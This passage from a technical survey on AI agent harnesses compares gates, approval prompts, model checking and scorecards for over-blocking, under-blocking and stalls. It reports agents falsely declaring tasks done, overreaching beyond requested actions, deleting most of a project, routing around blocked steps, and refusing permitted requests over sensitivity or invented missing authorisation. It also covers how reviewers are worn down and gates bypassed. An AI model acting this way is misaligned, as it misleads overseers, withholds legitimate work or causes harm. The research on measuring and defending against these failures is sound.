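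Some of the rejections may have been correct. For example, stopping the agent that tried to read a forbidden path protected the hidden tests. But the gateway's false-accept rate (its miss rate), the share of invalid requests it would let through, cannot be calculated from the trial because the published data do not count the invalid requests or record the official state before and after each one. Zhao and colleagues showed that the checks exist in the code and that jobs ended with rejection labels, but a gateway that rejected every request would also have finalised 0 of 19 jobs. They recommend that future tests submit deliberately corrupted requests alongside valid ones and measure both false accepts and false rejections.

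### How strict checks multiply

A job has to pass every one of LoopSkill's checks, so failures add up across the checks, as false blocks do over a long run. If an agent passes each of ten independent checks 90% of the time, it passes all ten 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the time. To pass all ten 90% of the time, it would need to pass each one about 99% of the time.

Ten checks is a realistic number for LoopSkill. After initialisation, the software can reject four operations in the Worker's assignment: preparing it, recording that the Controller sent it, submitting the report and acknowledging the result. The Reviewer's assignment involves the same four, and finalisation adds two. If agents passed each check 90% of the time, a job would have about a 35% chance of passing all ten, and the probability of no finalised jobs in 19 would be about 3 in 10,000. LoopSkill's agents therefore probably had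 a pass rate below 90% per check.

Retries help if the errors are random. With one independent retry at each check, a 90% pass rate becomes 99%, and the chance of passing all ten checks rises from 35% to 90%. But retries do little for an agent that misunderstands which digest a field needs, because it will probably make the same mistake again. They also take time, and LoopSkill had only half an hour.

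### Moving protocol work into the runtime

Zhao and colleagues do not propose to loosen the checks. They conclude that the model was doing too much work that ordinary software can do without error, such as copying identifiers and choosing digests. In their proposed redesign, the model still interprets the issue, writes the patch and responds to the review. The runtime takes over the deterministic work:

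- It computes digests and file paths from a simple reference that the model supplies.
- It fills in the version number, the assignment and the role.
- It builds each request from the same definition that the gateway uses to check it, so the two cannot disagree about the format.
- It pauses the timer and confirms the pause in a single operation.

If the runtime handles eight of the ten checks in the earlier example and passes each 99.9% of the time, while the model still passes each of the other two 90% of the time, the chance of passing all ten rises from 35% to 80%.

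The runtime must compute the digest from the files the Worker produced, so that a report about the wrong version fails the check. If the runtime instead copied the expected answer into the request, the check would always pass.

Lost acknowledgements need a different change. Zhao and colleagues want a send operation that has the same effect however often the Controller repeats it. If the platform cannot provide this, the runtime should investigate and return one of four results: the assignment arrived, it did not arrive and is safe to send, it arrived more than once, or its status is unknown. An unknown status would still pause the job, so the redesign would reduce these stalls but not eliminate them. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested the redesign.

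### When the model decides whether to stop

The harness also has to determine when a run is over, and many leave this to the model. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites one released in August 2026 whose documentation describes a loop that ends when the agent reports that it has finished.

Agents sometimes continue when they should stop, and sometimes stop too early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with a persistent obstacle. After the agents had seen enough evidence to stop, they used an average of 54.5% of their remaining budget on further calls. In a second setting with an extra tool, they used 25.2%. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes an agent that stopped too early when asked to restore a phone connection to at least 200 megabits per second. It measured 27.5 and declared the task done, and the run ended.

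Wang and colleagues asked models to end each message to a customer with a tag naming the current stage of the task, then compared the tags with the true state of the simulated environment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the stage correctly more than 90% of the time before acting and nearly 90% after finishing, but at most 11.5% of the time in the middle of a task. GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time at the end, where it usually erred by naming an earlier stage. Its figures come from a lenient reading of its replies, which it wrapped in a data format that the strict parser rejected. A harness using that parser would have found no valid tag in any of them.

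To measure the effect of such errors, the researchers replayed 336 recorded sessions under two rules for deciding whether to continue. Under the first, the harness relied on the model's own markers and ended the session if a marker was missing or indicated that the task was complete. Under the second, the runtime ignored the markers and inferred the stage from the environment.

| Outcome | Model's markers decide | Runtime decides |
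|---|---|---|
| Ended correctly | 114 | 164 |
| Dead end (missing marker) | 62 | 0 |
| Stopped too early | 8 | 0 |
| Never finished | 152 | 172 |

The zeros follow from the design, because a rule that ignores markers cannot end a session over a missing or false one. The informative result is that, of the 70 sessions the marker rule had cut off, 50 went on to finish and 20 did not. Recordings were not enough to predict how an agent responds to a block, but they are enough for this comparison, because a rule that ends the session leaves no later behaviour to predict.

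Wang and colleagues also ran eight models in live sessions on simulated tasks, with 576 sessions in each condition. A stall here means the agent handed control back to a simulated user who had nothing to add, so each was waiting for the other.

| What controls the session | Tasks completed | Dead ends | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's markers | 40.8% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Whether the model calls a tool | 53.8% | 0% | 45.5% |
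| The runtime, with a plain reminder to continue | 40.8% | 0% | 59.0% |
| The runtime, with a reminder that also permits default values | 81.1% | 0% | 18.6% |

Giving control to the runtime with a plain reminder removed the dead ends, but more sessions stalled, so completion was no higher than in the marker condition. Completion doubled when the reminder also told the agent to "use defaults for the rest" and carry out the remaining steps. In a real deployment, such a reminder could lead an agent to skip a question it should ask.

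The live conditions differed in more than the stopping rule. For example, only agents in the marker condition had instructions about reporting, and the runtime conditions also changed how the conversation continued. The gap between the first two conditions varied widely among models. Seven completed more tasks without markers, but one completed 25 percentage points fewer.

### Lifecycle properties in temporal logic

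Designers can look for some stalls before running any agent by specifying the properties a task's lifecycle must satisfy and checking a model of the system against them. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* proposes 14 such properties for sub-tasks, the pieces an agent divides a user's request into. After it is created, a sub-task may wait for others before it becomes ready. The harness then dispatches it to a tool or another agent, or works on it directly. The sub-task ends as completed, cancelled or in error. A failed sub-task may be retried or switch to a fallback.

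The properties use temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. AG means "at every point of every possible run", AF means "eventually, whatever happens", EF means "eventually, in at least one possible run", and AX means "at the next step, whatever happens". Here are four examples, with the notation slightly simplified:

| Requirement | Kind | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Every created sub-task eventually ends | Liveness | AG(created → AF(completed or error or cancelled)) |
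| No sub-task waits for others forever | Liveness | AG(waiting → AF(not waiting)) |
| A sub-task can only become completed from "in progress" | Safety | AG(completed → previous state was in progress) |
| A scheduled retry goes ahead if the retry policy permits | Transition constraint | AG(retry scheduled and permitted → AX dispatching) |

The first property rules out an endless retry loop. If a sub-task can cycle without limit from failed through retry scheduled, dispatching and in progress, and back to failed, a model checker will report that loop as a counterexample. The designer can fix it by adding a retry limit to the model and the software.

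A harness that sends every sub-task straight to error also satisfies the first property. All 60 runs in the LoopSkill trial reached an end state, but none of the LoopSkill jobs was finalised.

The same paper describes one of its 16 properties for the main agent as "It is always possible to reach a state" in which the agent replies to the user, but writes it as the weaker formula EF(reply). Evaluated at the start of a run, EF(reply) requires only that some possible run contain a reply. A system that answers some users and deadlocks on the rest would satisfy it. AG(EF(reply)) requires that a reply remain possible from every state the system can reach, which is the nonblocking condition from supervisory control.

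Another property requires that every call to an outside agent eventually get a response. The harness can ensure this by counting a timeout as a response, but a timeout, like a lost acknowledgement, leaves it unclear whether the action took effect.

### What checking a model can show

A model checker explores every state that a model can reach, including states that arise only from rare orders of events and that testing would probably miss. *CIR+CVN* (2026) checks models of concurrent programs for both deadlock and livelock. A deadlock is an unfinished state with no possible next step, so the checker finds every deadlock in the model and raises no false alarms. For livelock, it looks for loops that never pass through a finished state. Livelock is impossible in the model if there are no such loops. The checker only warns about a loop it finds, because the program may still leave the loop in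 practice, depending on which process runs next.

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such checks help real agents. A language model wrote rules for several agents that shared resources and sent each other messages. A model checker then searched for deadlocks and other violations. It returned the sequence of events that led to each one so that the language model could repair the rules. The rules for 30 of 48 tasks passed at the first attempt, and the rest needed at most four repairs. Each check took less than a minute, even with millions of states.

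The researchers then gave the rules to agents as instructions. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1% of runs with unchecked rules and 14.1% with checked rules. The checked rules contained no deadlock within the limits the checker explored, but the agents did not always follow them. In a separate comparison, 8.8% of runs still deadlocked because agents took steps in the wrong order. The monitor checked which messages and resources each agent could use, but not the order of use. The checker had also not tested for livelock or guaranteed completion.

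A proof can also leave out the feature that causes the trouble. *Bounded Loops* describes a proof that a certain harness always terminates. The proof covers task graphs without loops and excludes rerunning a finished step after a later one fails, because allowing that would invalidate the proof.

Checking is most practical when the developer has written the workflow as a graph. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts these graphs from four agent frameworks and looks for faults such as steps with no way forward and exits that no path reaches. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, *Agentproof* found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows and can check a graph of 5,000 steps in under a second. An agent with an unrestricted shell has no such graph. None of the studies in the survey applied model checking to realistic tasks of that kind, which can involve hundreds of actions.

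## Sending the decision to a person

When a harness cannot determine whether an action is authorised, it can ask the user. The user may know facts that aren't in the conversation and, unlike a classifier, can grant permission on the spot. But an approval prompt replaces the block with a delay of unknown length, and users make mistakes too.

### How prompts queue up

Suppose each agent produces 20 prompts an hour and the reviewer takes 20 seconds on average to answer each. Each agent then uses 400 seconds of the reviewer's hour, or 11%. If prompts arrive at random and answering times vary widely, queueing theory gives the average time from prompt to answer as 20 seconds divided by the share of the reviewer's time that is free.

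| Agents | Reviewer's time used | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 23 seconds |
| 3 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 6 | 67% | 1 minute |
| 8 | 89% | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 111% | Keeps growing |

With ten agents, 200 prompts arrive each hour and the reviewer can answer only 180, so the backlog grows by 20 prompts an hour. After an eight-hour day, 160 prompts are waiting, which is 53 minutes of work.

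This assumes that agents carry on with other work, and keep producing prompts, while they wait. If each agent stops until it has an answer, the queue cannot be longer than the number of agents, but the agents slow down. Ten agents can get at most 18 answers an hour each, and twenty agents at most 9. Once the person is answering as fast as they can, adding agents does not increase the number of approved actions.

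The reviewer can clear the backlog by reading less carefully. At 15 seconds per prompt, reviewing ten agents takes only 83% of the reviewer's time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure, because reviewers still answer the prompts.

### What people catch

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The figures are weak evidence for that, because most prompts concern harmless commands and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the approach.

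In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The two judges' decisions also show how much a person would add to the classifier:

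| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, barely more than the classifier alone.

Sampling error cannot explain a gap this large, but the study's design might have widened it. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad approval. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the study cannot distinguish between a few testers being consistently careful and all testers tending to catch about one such command in seven. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

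The comparison also lacks comparable false-block rates. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. The classifier's false-block rate of 0.4% comes from an earlier version tested on a different set of actions, and Anthropic gives no such rate for the testers. The study therefore shows that the testers missed most of the planted commands, but not how they compare with the classifier when both block the same share of legitimate actions.

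Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both errors. The participants worked outside the software industry and supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions, a false-block rate of about 6%. They averaged 8 seconds per decision.

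These participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, but their job was easier because they had only 18 prompts, in plain language, and no other work to do. Some of their "misses" may not have been mistakes. When the assistant proposed calling the airport to confirm a flight, 30 of the 34 approved, though nobody had asked for the call. A user who wanted that call authorised it by approving it. By contrast, only 7 approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

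Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, and had a model grade how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

This evidence is observational, since users chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions out of 10,000, but the pipeline flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. The seriously harmful sessions would then make up 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode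 sessions, although the two modes were equally safe.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to examine prompts less carefully after answering many of them. In Anthropic's study, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Fatigue plausibly explains the testers' decline, but those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

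A similar change appears over longer periods in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code changes submitted by agents. Among those whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% approved more over time and 35% less. The reviewers' comments suggested that they were also examining the changes less, so improvement in the agents may not fully justify the higher approval.

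If reviewers tire enough, asking them about more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the gate sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 72% of actions, the share of dangerous ones that got through fell to 22%, even though the gate let some through unreviewed. This result follows from the assumed decline, and nobody has yet measured how reliability changes as real people review agents' actions.

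According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to wear reviewers down or to give them harmless-looking summaries to approve.

Knowing about the danger does not seem to make users more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and asked how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Of these users, 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The share was 36% for access to the internet or external tools and 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files.

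| Group | Often approve at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully review most or all generated code | 61% |
| Other respondents | 67% |
| Know of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents | 70% |
| Know of none | 43% |

The difference between careful and less careful code reviewers could easily be due to chance. The difference between the last two groups is statistically significant and remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Heavy users may still both hear about more incidents and approve actions more freely, in ways the adjustment did not capture. Respondents who gave agents more autonomy tended to review actions less closely and did not compensate with other safeguards.

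The answers are self-reported, and the respondents are not a representative sample of developers. Approving an action without close review is also not always a mistake, since many actions are harmless. Still, the survey suggests that a team cannot assume its careful code reviewers also check what an agent does while writing the code. A command that deletes a database, for example, may leave no trace in the code they review.

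### How over-blocking becomes under-blocking

Users who tire of prompts can also switch them off. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, from around June 2026, show how common this was:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Of these rules, the broadest allow any shell command (5%) or any command that starts an interpreter such as Python (another 43%), which can itself run almost anything.
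- 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. About 48% of users had effectively opened the shell to the agent in the first case, and about 24% in the second. The 62% figure combines very different choices, because "don't ask again" may cover only one harmless command.

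A strict gate can therefore let through more violations than a lax one. Suppose a strict gate misses 10% of violations but annoys users so much that they bypass it in 25% of sessions. If violations are equally common in all sessions, the overall miss rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 32.5%. If a laxer gate misses 20% of violations but users bypass it in only 5% of sessions, its overall miss rate is 24%. Tests run only with the gate switched on would wrongly rank the strict gate as safer.

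In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or could have done so. User review was a factor in 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. People mostly report what went wrong, so these counts do not show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

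Harness designers can limit the damage from old permissions. Claude Code's auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, so the classifier still checks the commands those rules would have allowed. The rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

### Asking fewer and better questions

One response to fatigue is to ask people only about higher-impact or uncertain actions, an approach Microsoft has argued for, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. In one of Yan's conditions, a model screened the actions first and cut the prompts from 18 to 10, which included all seven overreaching actions. Participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% when they saw every action. Screening saved effort without making people noticeably more careful, but a session of 18 prompts probably causes little fatigue anyway.

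Users can also decide in advance. Yan asked a third group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the task. They approved 67% of the overreach that reached them and blocked only about 40% of all overreach, less than the group asked to approve every action. Yan assigned some of this group's participants separately rather than at random, and the study does not establish why the group approved more.

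A harness might also learn from earlier answers, but those answers can mislead it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. If a harness turned 20 tired approvals into a standing rule, it would keep allowing actions that the user had approved without much thought. Refusals are ambiguous too. A user who refuses one deletion may object to that command or to deleting anything at all, and an agent that assumes the first may propose another deletion. The paper recommends that permission systems let users say which they mean.

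Prompts can also include more of the information people need to decide. Zhong and colleagues found that 31 of the 290 reports involved prompts with too little information, such as a request to run a script with no indication of what it did. Their alternative, a file system called YoloFS, lets the agent change files in a staging area and has the user review all the changes together at the end. It still prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak.

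On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and they interrupted the user less often. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. This protection covers only changes to files, and it depends on the final review, where a tired user can overlook one bad change in a long list.

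### Warning or asking instead of blocking

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a gate meant never to block a harmless action outright. It gives each action one of four verdicts. "Allow" lets the action run, "warn" lets it run but shows a caution, "review" pauses it for a person or a stronger automated check, and "block" refuses it. When its assessment of a probably legitimate action is uncertain, the gate may warn or ask for review but not block. In a simulation that replayed 45,000 actions, it blocked no harmless ones.

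This is a test result rather than a guarantee, and the replay reused a much smaller set of labelled actions, none of which came from live use. Yang's three test sets contain about 380 harmless actions in total, and blocking none of them is consistent with a true rate of wrongful blocks of up to about 0.8%.

Yang writes that false alarms cause users "friction", and some of it falls on the reviewer. On one test set, GPT-5.5, acting as the judge by itself, gave 19.7% of harmless actions a verdict other than "allow" without blocking any of them. If all of these went to review, an agent making 200 harmless calls an hour would produce about 39 prompts an hour, and five such agents would overload a reviewer who takes 20 seconds per prompt. AgentTrust's best configuration on the same test set cut the false-alarm rate to 2.1%, or about 4 prompts an hour for each agent.

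Sending the decision to a person can also reduce safety. A warning does not stop an action, so if the action was a violation, the user learns of it too late. A review stops a violation only if the reviewer catches it, and the reviewer is more likely to approve it if most earlier alarms were false. During an unattended run, an unanswered request for review blocks the action, even though it is not counted as a block.

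### Whether a rejection prevents the action

Even a reviewer's correct decision is useful only if the harness enforces it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested approval, cancellation and time limits in six open-source agent frameworks and found that none reliably prevented actions from taking effect after a stop.

Five of the frameworks can ask for approval before an action runs. In all five, the pause did not always stop everything the agent was doing, so an action could take effect while the person was still deciding, and rejecting it afterwards did not undo it. Some frameworks could also repeat a completed action when a paused run resumed, or let an action finish after reporting that the run had been cancelled or had timed out. These failures occur only under particular conditions. On realistic customer-service tasks, models usually made consequential changes one at a time, so the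 gap in approval rarely showed. Khan argues that current models tend to work this way but the frameworks do not enforce it.

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program outside the framework. Each tool must get a release from SoundGate before it does anything that affects the outside world. SoundGate enforces four rules:

- It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
- It never releases a rejected action, even if the agent submits it again.
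- It releases each action at most once.
- It refuses further actions from a cancelled run.

In tests on all six frameworks, SoundGate prevented every failure Khan had measured in them and still released legitimate actions. Only the submitted action has to wait, so the agent can continue with other work. This protection works only if every tool goes through SoundGate, and Khan describes operating-system restrictions that stop a tool from going around it. SoundGate cannot recall an action it has already released.

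SoundGate's four rules cover only safety, so if nobody answers, SoundGate holds the action forever. Khan shows that a separate timer can reject any request that has waited too long, which gives the agent a definite answer and keeps a late approval from taking effect. The timer's limit has to allow for time spent in the queue. In the earlier example with six agents, about 37% of requests take longer than a minute, so a one-minute limit would reject many legitimate actions before the reviewer had finished reviewing them.

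## Measuring over-blocking, under-blocking and stalls together

A timer that rejects unanswered approval requests turns some stalls into false blocks. To tell whether that is an improvement, an evaluator has to count both in the same runs. Most published tests count only one or two of the ways a gate can fail, even though the gate that looks best on one count can look worst on another.

### Four outcomes for a run

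A scorecard can start by sorting runs into four outcomes:

- **Finished safely:** the agent completed the task, and no action that should have been stopped took effect.
- **Finished with a violation:** the agent completed the task, but at least one such action took effect.
- **Stalled:** the task was legitimate and possible, but the agent did not complete it within the limit on time or money.
- **Rightly refused:** the request itself was forbidden, and the agent or the gate declined it.

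Some runs break a rule and then stall, and the tester needs to count these separately. A run is "completed" if its result passes a check. Zhao and colleagues called this efficacy, one of their four axes for LoopSkill. Agents also fail many tasks without a gate, so the tester has to run the same tasks with the gate off and compare the results.

The scorecard also needs the false-block rate and miss rate per action, the time and money lost to blocks, and the number of times a person stepped in, because outcomes alone do not explain why a gate did well or badly.

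### A worked example

Suppose a team tests two gates on 1,000 tasks, all of which the agent can finish. In 100 of them, the agent proposes one dangerous action. Assume also that every run with a violation finishes its task.

| Outcome | No gate | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 900 | 950 | 890 |
| Finished with a violation | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Stalled | 0 | 30 | 105 |
| Total finished | 1,000 | 970 | 895 |

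No run is rightly refused, because every task is legitimate.

If the team counts finished tasks, no gate is best, then A, then B. If it counts violations, the order is reversed. If it counts tasks finished safely, A is best, then no gate, then B.

Each of these counts weights violations and stalls differently. Counting finished tasks gives no weight to violations, counting violations gives no weight to stalls, and counting tasks finished safely weights the two equally. Gate B prevents 15 more violations than gate A but causes 75 more stalls, so B is better only if a violation is more than five times as bad as a stall. Gate A prevents 80 violations and causes 30 stalls, so it is better than no gate if a violation is more than 0.375 times as bad as a stall.

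Five stalls are easy to justify if they prevent a leak of customer records, but not if they prevent the deletion of a branch that anyone can restore. A team whose violations vary this much should count them by severity.

### What per-action figures add

Suppose each task also involves 50 legitimate actions that the gate checks, or 50,000 in all.

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 20% (20 of 100) | 5% (5 of 100) |
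| False-block rate | 0.4% (200 of 50,000) | 2% (1,000 of 50,000) |
| Stalls in the 900 tasks with no dangerous proposal | 20 | 90 |
| Stalls in the 100 tasks with a dangerous proposal | 10 | 15 |

Most of B's stalls are in tasks where there was nothing to block, so the team should try to reduce false blocks. In the other 100 tasks, the agent may have stalled because it failed to find a safe way to continue after a correct block. A more helpful refusal message might prevent stalls of that kind, but a more accurate judge would not.

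False blocks also slow down runs that finish, and the four outcomes don't measure this delay. If each false block leads to a minute of retries, B's add almost 17 hours over the whole test and A's add a little over 3.

Human help can also hide stalls. Suppose a person steps in whenever B stalls and rescues 60 of the 105 stalled runs. B now has only 5 violations and finishes 950 tasks safely, as many as A. But it needed a person at least 105 times, which at ten minutes each is more than 17 hours of work. A fair comparison would give this help to both A and B, or to neither.

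### Safe Success

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HARDE*, combine safety and completion in a single figure called Safe Success, which they use to guide an automated search for better harnesses. Each test case contains a legitimate task that the agent can complete and an attack that tries to make the agent do something harmful. For case i, uᵢ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if not, while aᵢ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if not. Over N cases,

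Safe Success = (1/N) × Σ (1 − aᵢ) × uᵢ

A case therefore scores 1 only if the agent completes the task and the attack fails. A gate that blocks everything scores zero, and so does an agent that completes every task but lets every attack succeed. If the dangerous proposals in the worked example came from attacks, Safe Success would be 90% without a gate, 95% with A and 89% with B.

Measuring Safe Success directly is better than deriving it from separate completion and safety rates. If an agent completes half its tasks and resists half the attacks, its Safe Success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how often it does both in the same run.

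But Safe Success does not distinguish between causes of failure. Liu and colleagues tested several harnesses on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of long tasks in which the agent's instructions also contain a hidden harmful assignment. Two of their partial designs had similar Safe Success scores, 39.3% and 36.5%. Attacks succeeded in 15.4% of runs with the higher-scoring design and 3.6% with the other. The test used at most 14 cases, so the ranking is uncertain, but a team worried about attacks would want to know about the difference in attack success.

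Publishing the completion rate and the attack rate with Safe Success solves part of this problem, because readers can use the three rates to work out how often each combination of completion and attack outcomes occurred.

| Result on SHADE-Arena | Higher-scoring design | Lower-scoring design |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, attack failed (Safe Success) | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Task completed, attack succeeded | 3.6% | 0% |
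| Task not completed, attack succeeded | 11.8% | 3.6% |
| Task not completed, attack failed | 45.3% | 59.9% |

The last row still combines failures caused by false blocks, stalls and task difficulty. Difficulty probably explains many of them, since even without a defence the agent completed only 41.9% of tasks.

Safe Success also gives no credit for a correct refusal, though this doesn't matter on a test where every task is legitimate. Suppose the team adds 100 forbidden requests to the worked example. Refusing one scores zero because the task is not done, and carrying one out scores zero because it is a violation. Gate A would score 950 out of 1,100, or 86%, whether it refused all of them or none.

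The share of test cases that contain an attack also affects which gate scores better. On the 100 tasks with a dangerous proposal, A safely finishes 70 and B finishes 80. On all 1,000 tasks, A safely finishes 60 more than B. A test with an attack in every case gives little weight to the harm a gate does on ordinary work, so it should come with a second test that has no attacks. Liu and colleagues report a no-attack test separately.

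### Pairing permitted and forbidden requests

Siu and colleagues give credit for correct refusals in SudoBench's 135 paired requests. They award a point only if the agent is right on both halves of a pair. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that flips a coin for each request would score about 25%.

The researchers first tested ten leading models without any information about authorisation, then gave them two facts that a harness can supply: who wrote each document the agent reads, and what the current user may do. They also calculated the effect of adding a gate that blocks every forbidden call and nothing else.

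| What the model did in each pair | No information | Both facts | Both facts and a perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 5.8% | 49.3% | 62.9% |
| Acted both times | 55.2% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Acted neither time | 34.4% | 36.2% | 37.1% |
| Acted only when forbidden | 4.7% | 0.9% | 0% |

The two facts mostly stopped models from acting when they should not, but did little for permitted requests, and models still failed more than a third of those. Even a perfect gate cannot prevent these failures, because it can block a call but cannot make one that the model never proposes. In a scorecard, they would look like stalls caused by the gate, though the gate blocked nothing. Only a comparison with ungated runs would show their cause.

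The overall score also hides opposite weaknesses. With both facts, GPT-5.4 and three other models refused 98% to 100% of forbidden requests but completed only 33% to 61% of permitted ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of permitted requests but refused only 32% of forbidden ones. A gate would help Grok a lot but would do little for the other four models.

Siu and colleagues examined 500 failures on permitted requests. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as HR data, without mentioning any access rule. In another 12%, it said that an authorisation was missing, although the harness had not indicated this. Some failures came from the test itself. When both facts were supplied, 15% of the failures on permitted requests occurred because the run reached its five-turn limit, in some cases after the model tried to read a file that the test harness did not support.

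The perfect-gate figures were calculated from runs that had no gate. Each run ended once the model made the call in question, so the test does not cover what an agent does after a gate blocks its call.

### Tightening the rules in steps

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much restrictions hinder agents by running the same tasks under three policies. It used the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark and 12 combinations of model and harness. The loosest policy gave the agent full administrator rights and an open network. The middle policy removed the administrator rights. The strictest also limited the network to approved sites and made most of the file system read-only. These are sandbox limits rather than a gate, and the agent received ordinary system errors instead of explanations, but the same experimental design would work for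 a gate.

The researchers checked which tasks were still possible under the strictest policy. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 tasks, and they wrote a new solution that complied with the policy for another 32. The other seven required something the policy forbids. Across all 89 tasks, the strictest policy lowered success by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the model and harness. Across the 82 possible tasks, the drop was 2.4 to 13.5 points. Much of the overall drop therefore came from tasks that no agent could have completed within the rules. On those seven tasks, the best an agent could do was stop and report the conflict, but the benchmark doesn't score correct refusals.

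Faulty checks can also look like over-blocking. On one task, agents built the required tool in a folder where the policy let them write. The benchmark looked for the tool only in its usual location, and every run under the strictest policy failed. When the researchers corrected the check to accept either location, 80.6% passed.

They also classified how runs ended on the 82 possible tasks.

| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
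|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up. Most of the extra failures were timeouts, and most of the rest were wrong solutions. A test that records only "failed" would not separate the two, even though a longer time limit might help with timeouts and would do little for wrong solutions.

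The restrictions also raised costs, which success rates don't measure. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least on the full set of tasks, by 7.1 points, but its average cost per task rose by 167%. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by 18.0 points, and its cost rose by only 16%. On one task, run 100 times with restrictions and 100 times without, Luna succeeded about 84% of the time in both cases, but the restrictions almost tripled the median cost of a run. The agent usually got around a blocked step by building tools from source code or finding substitute data.

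*Permission Denied* measures the downsides of the restrictions but does not test how much harm they prevent. Its main comparison used only three runs for each task and policy, so small differences between models mean little.

### Harm during ordinary tasks

A test can also look for harmful actions in runs where nobody is attacking. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverEager-Bench, a set of 500 harmless requests that each leave room for an agent to do too much. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains junk, project files and an old file holding the only copy of a set of passwords. An agent that deletes everything would pass a test of completion because it removed the junk, but OverEager-Bench separately records that it deleted the passwords.

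Before using a scenario, the researchers checked that the agent could complete the task without crossing a line, and that a scripted reckless agent crossed at least one line that a scripted careful agent did not. This removed scenarios that agents would pass or fail regardless of how careful they were.

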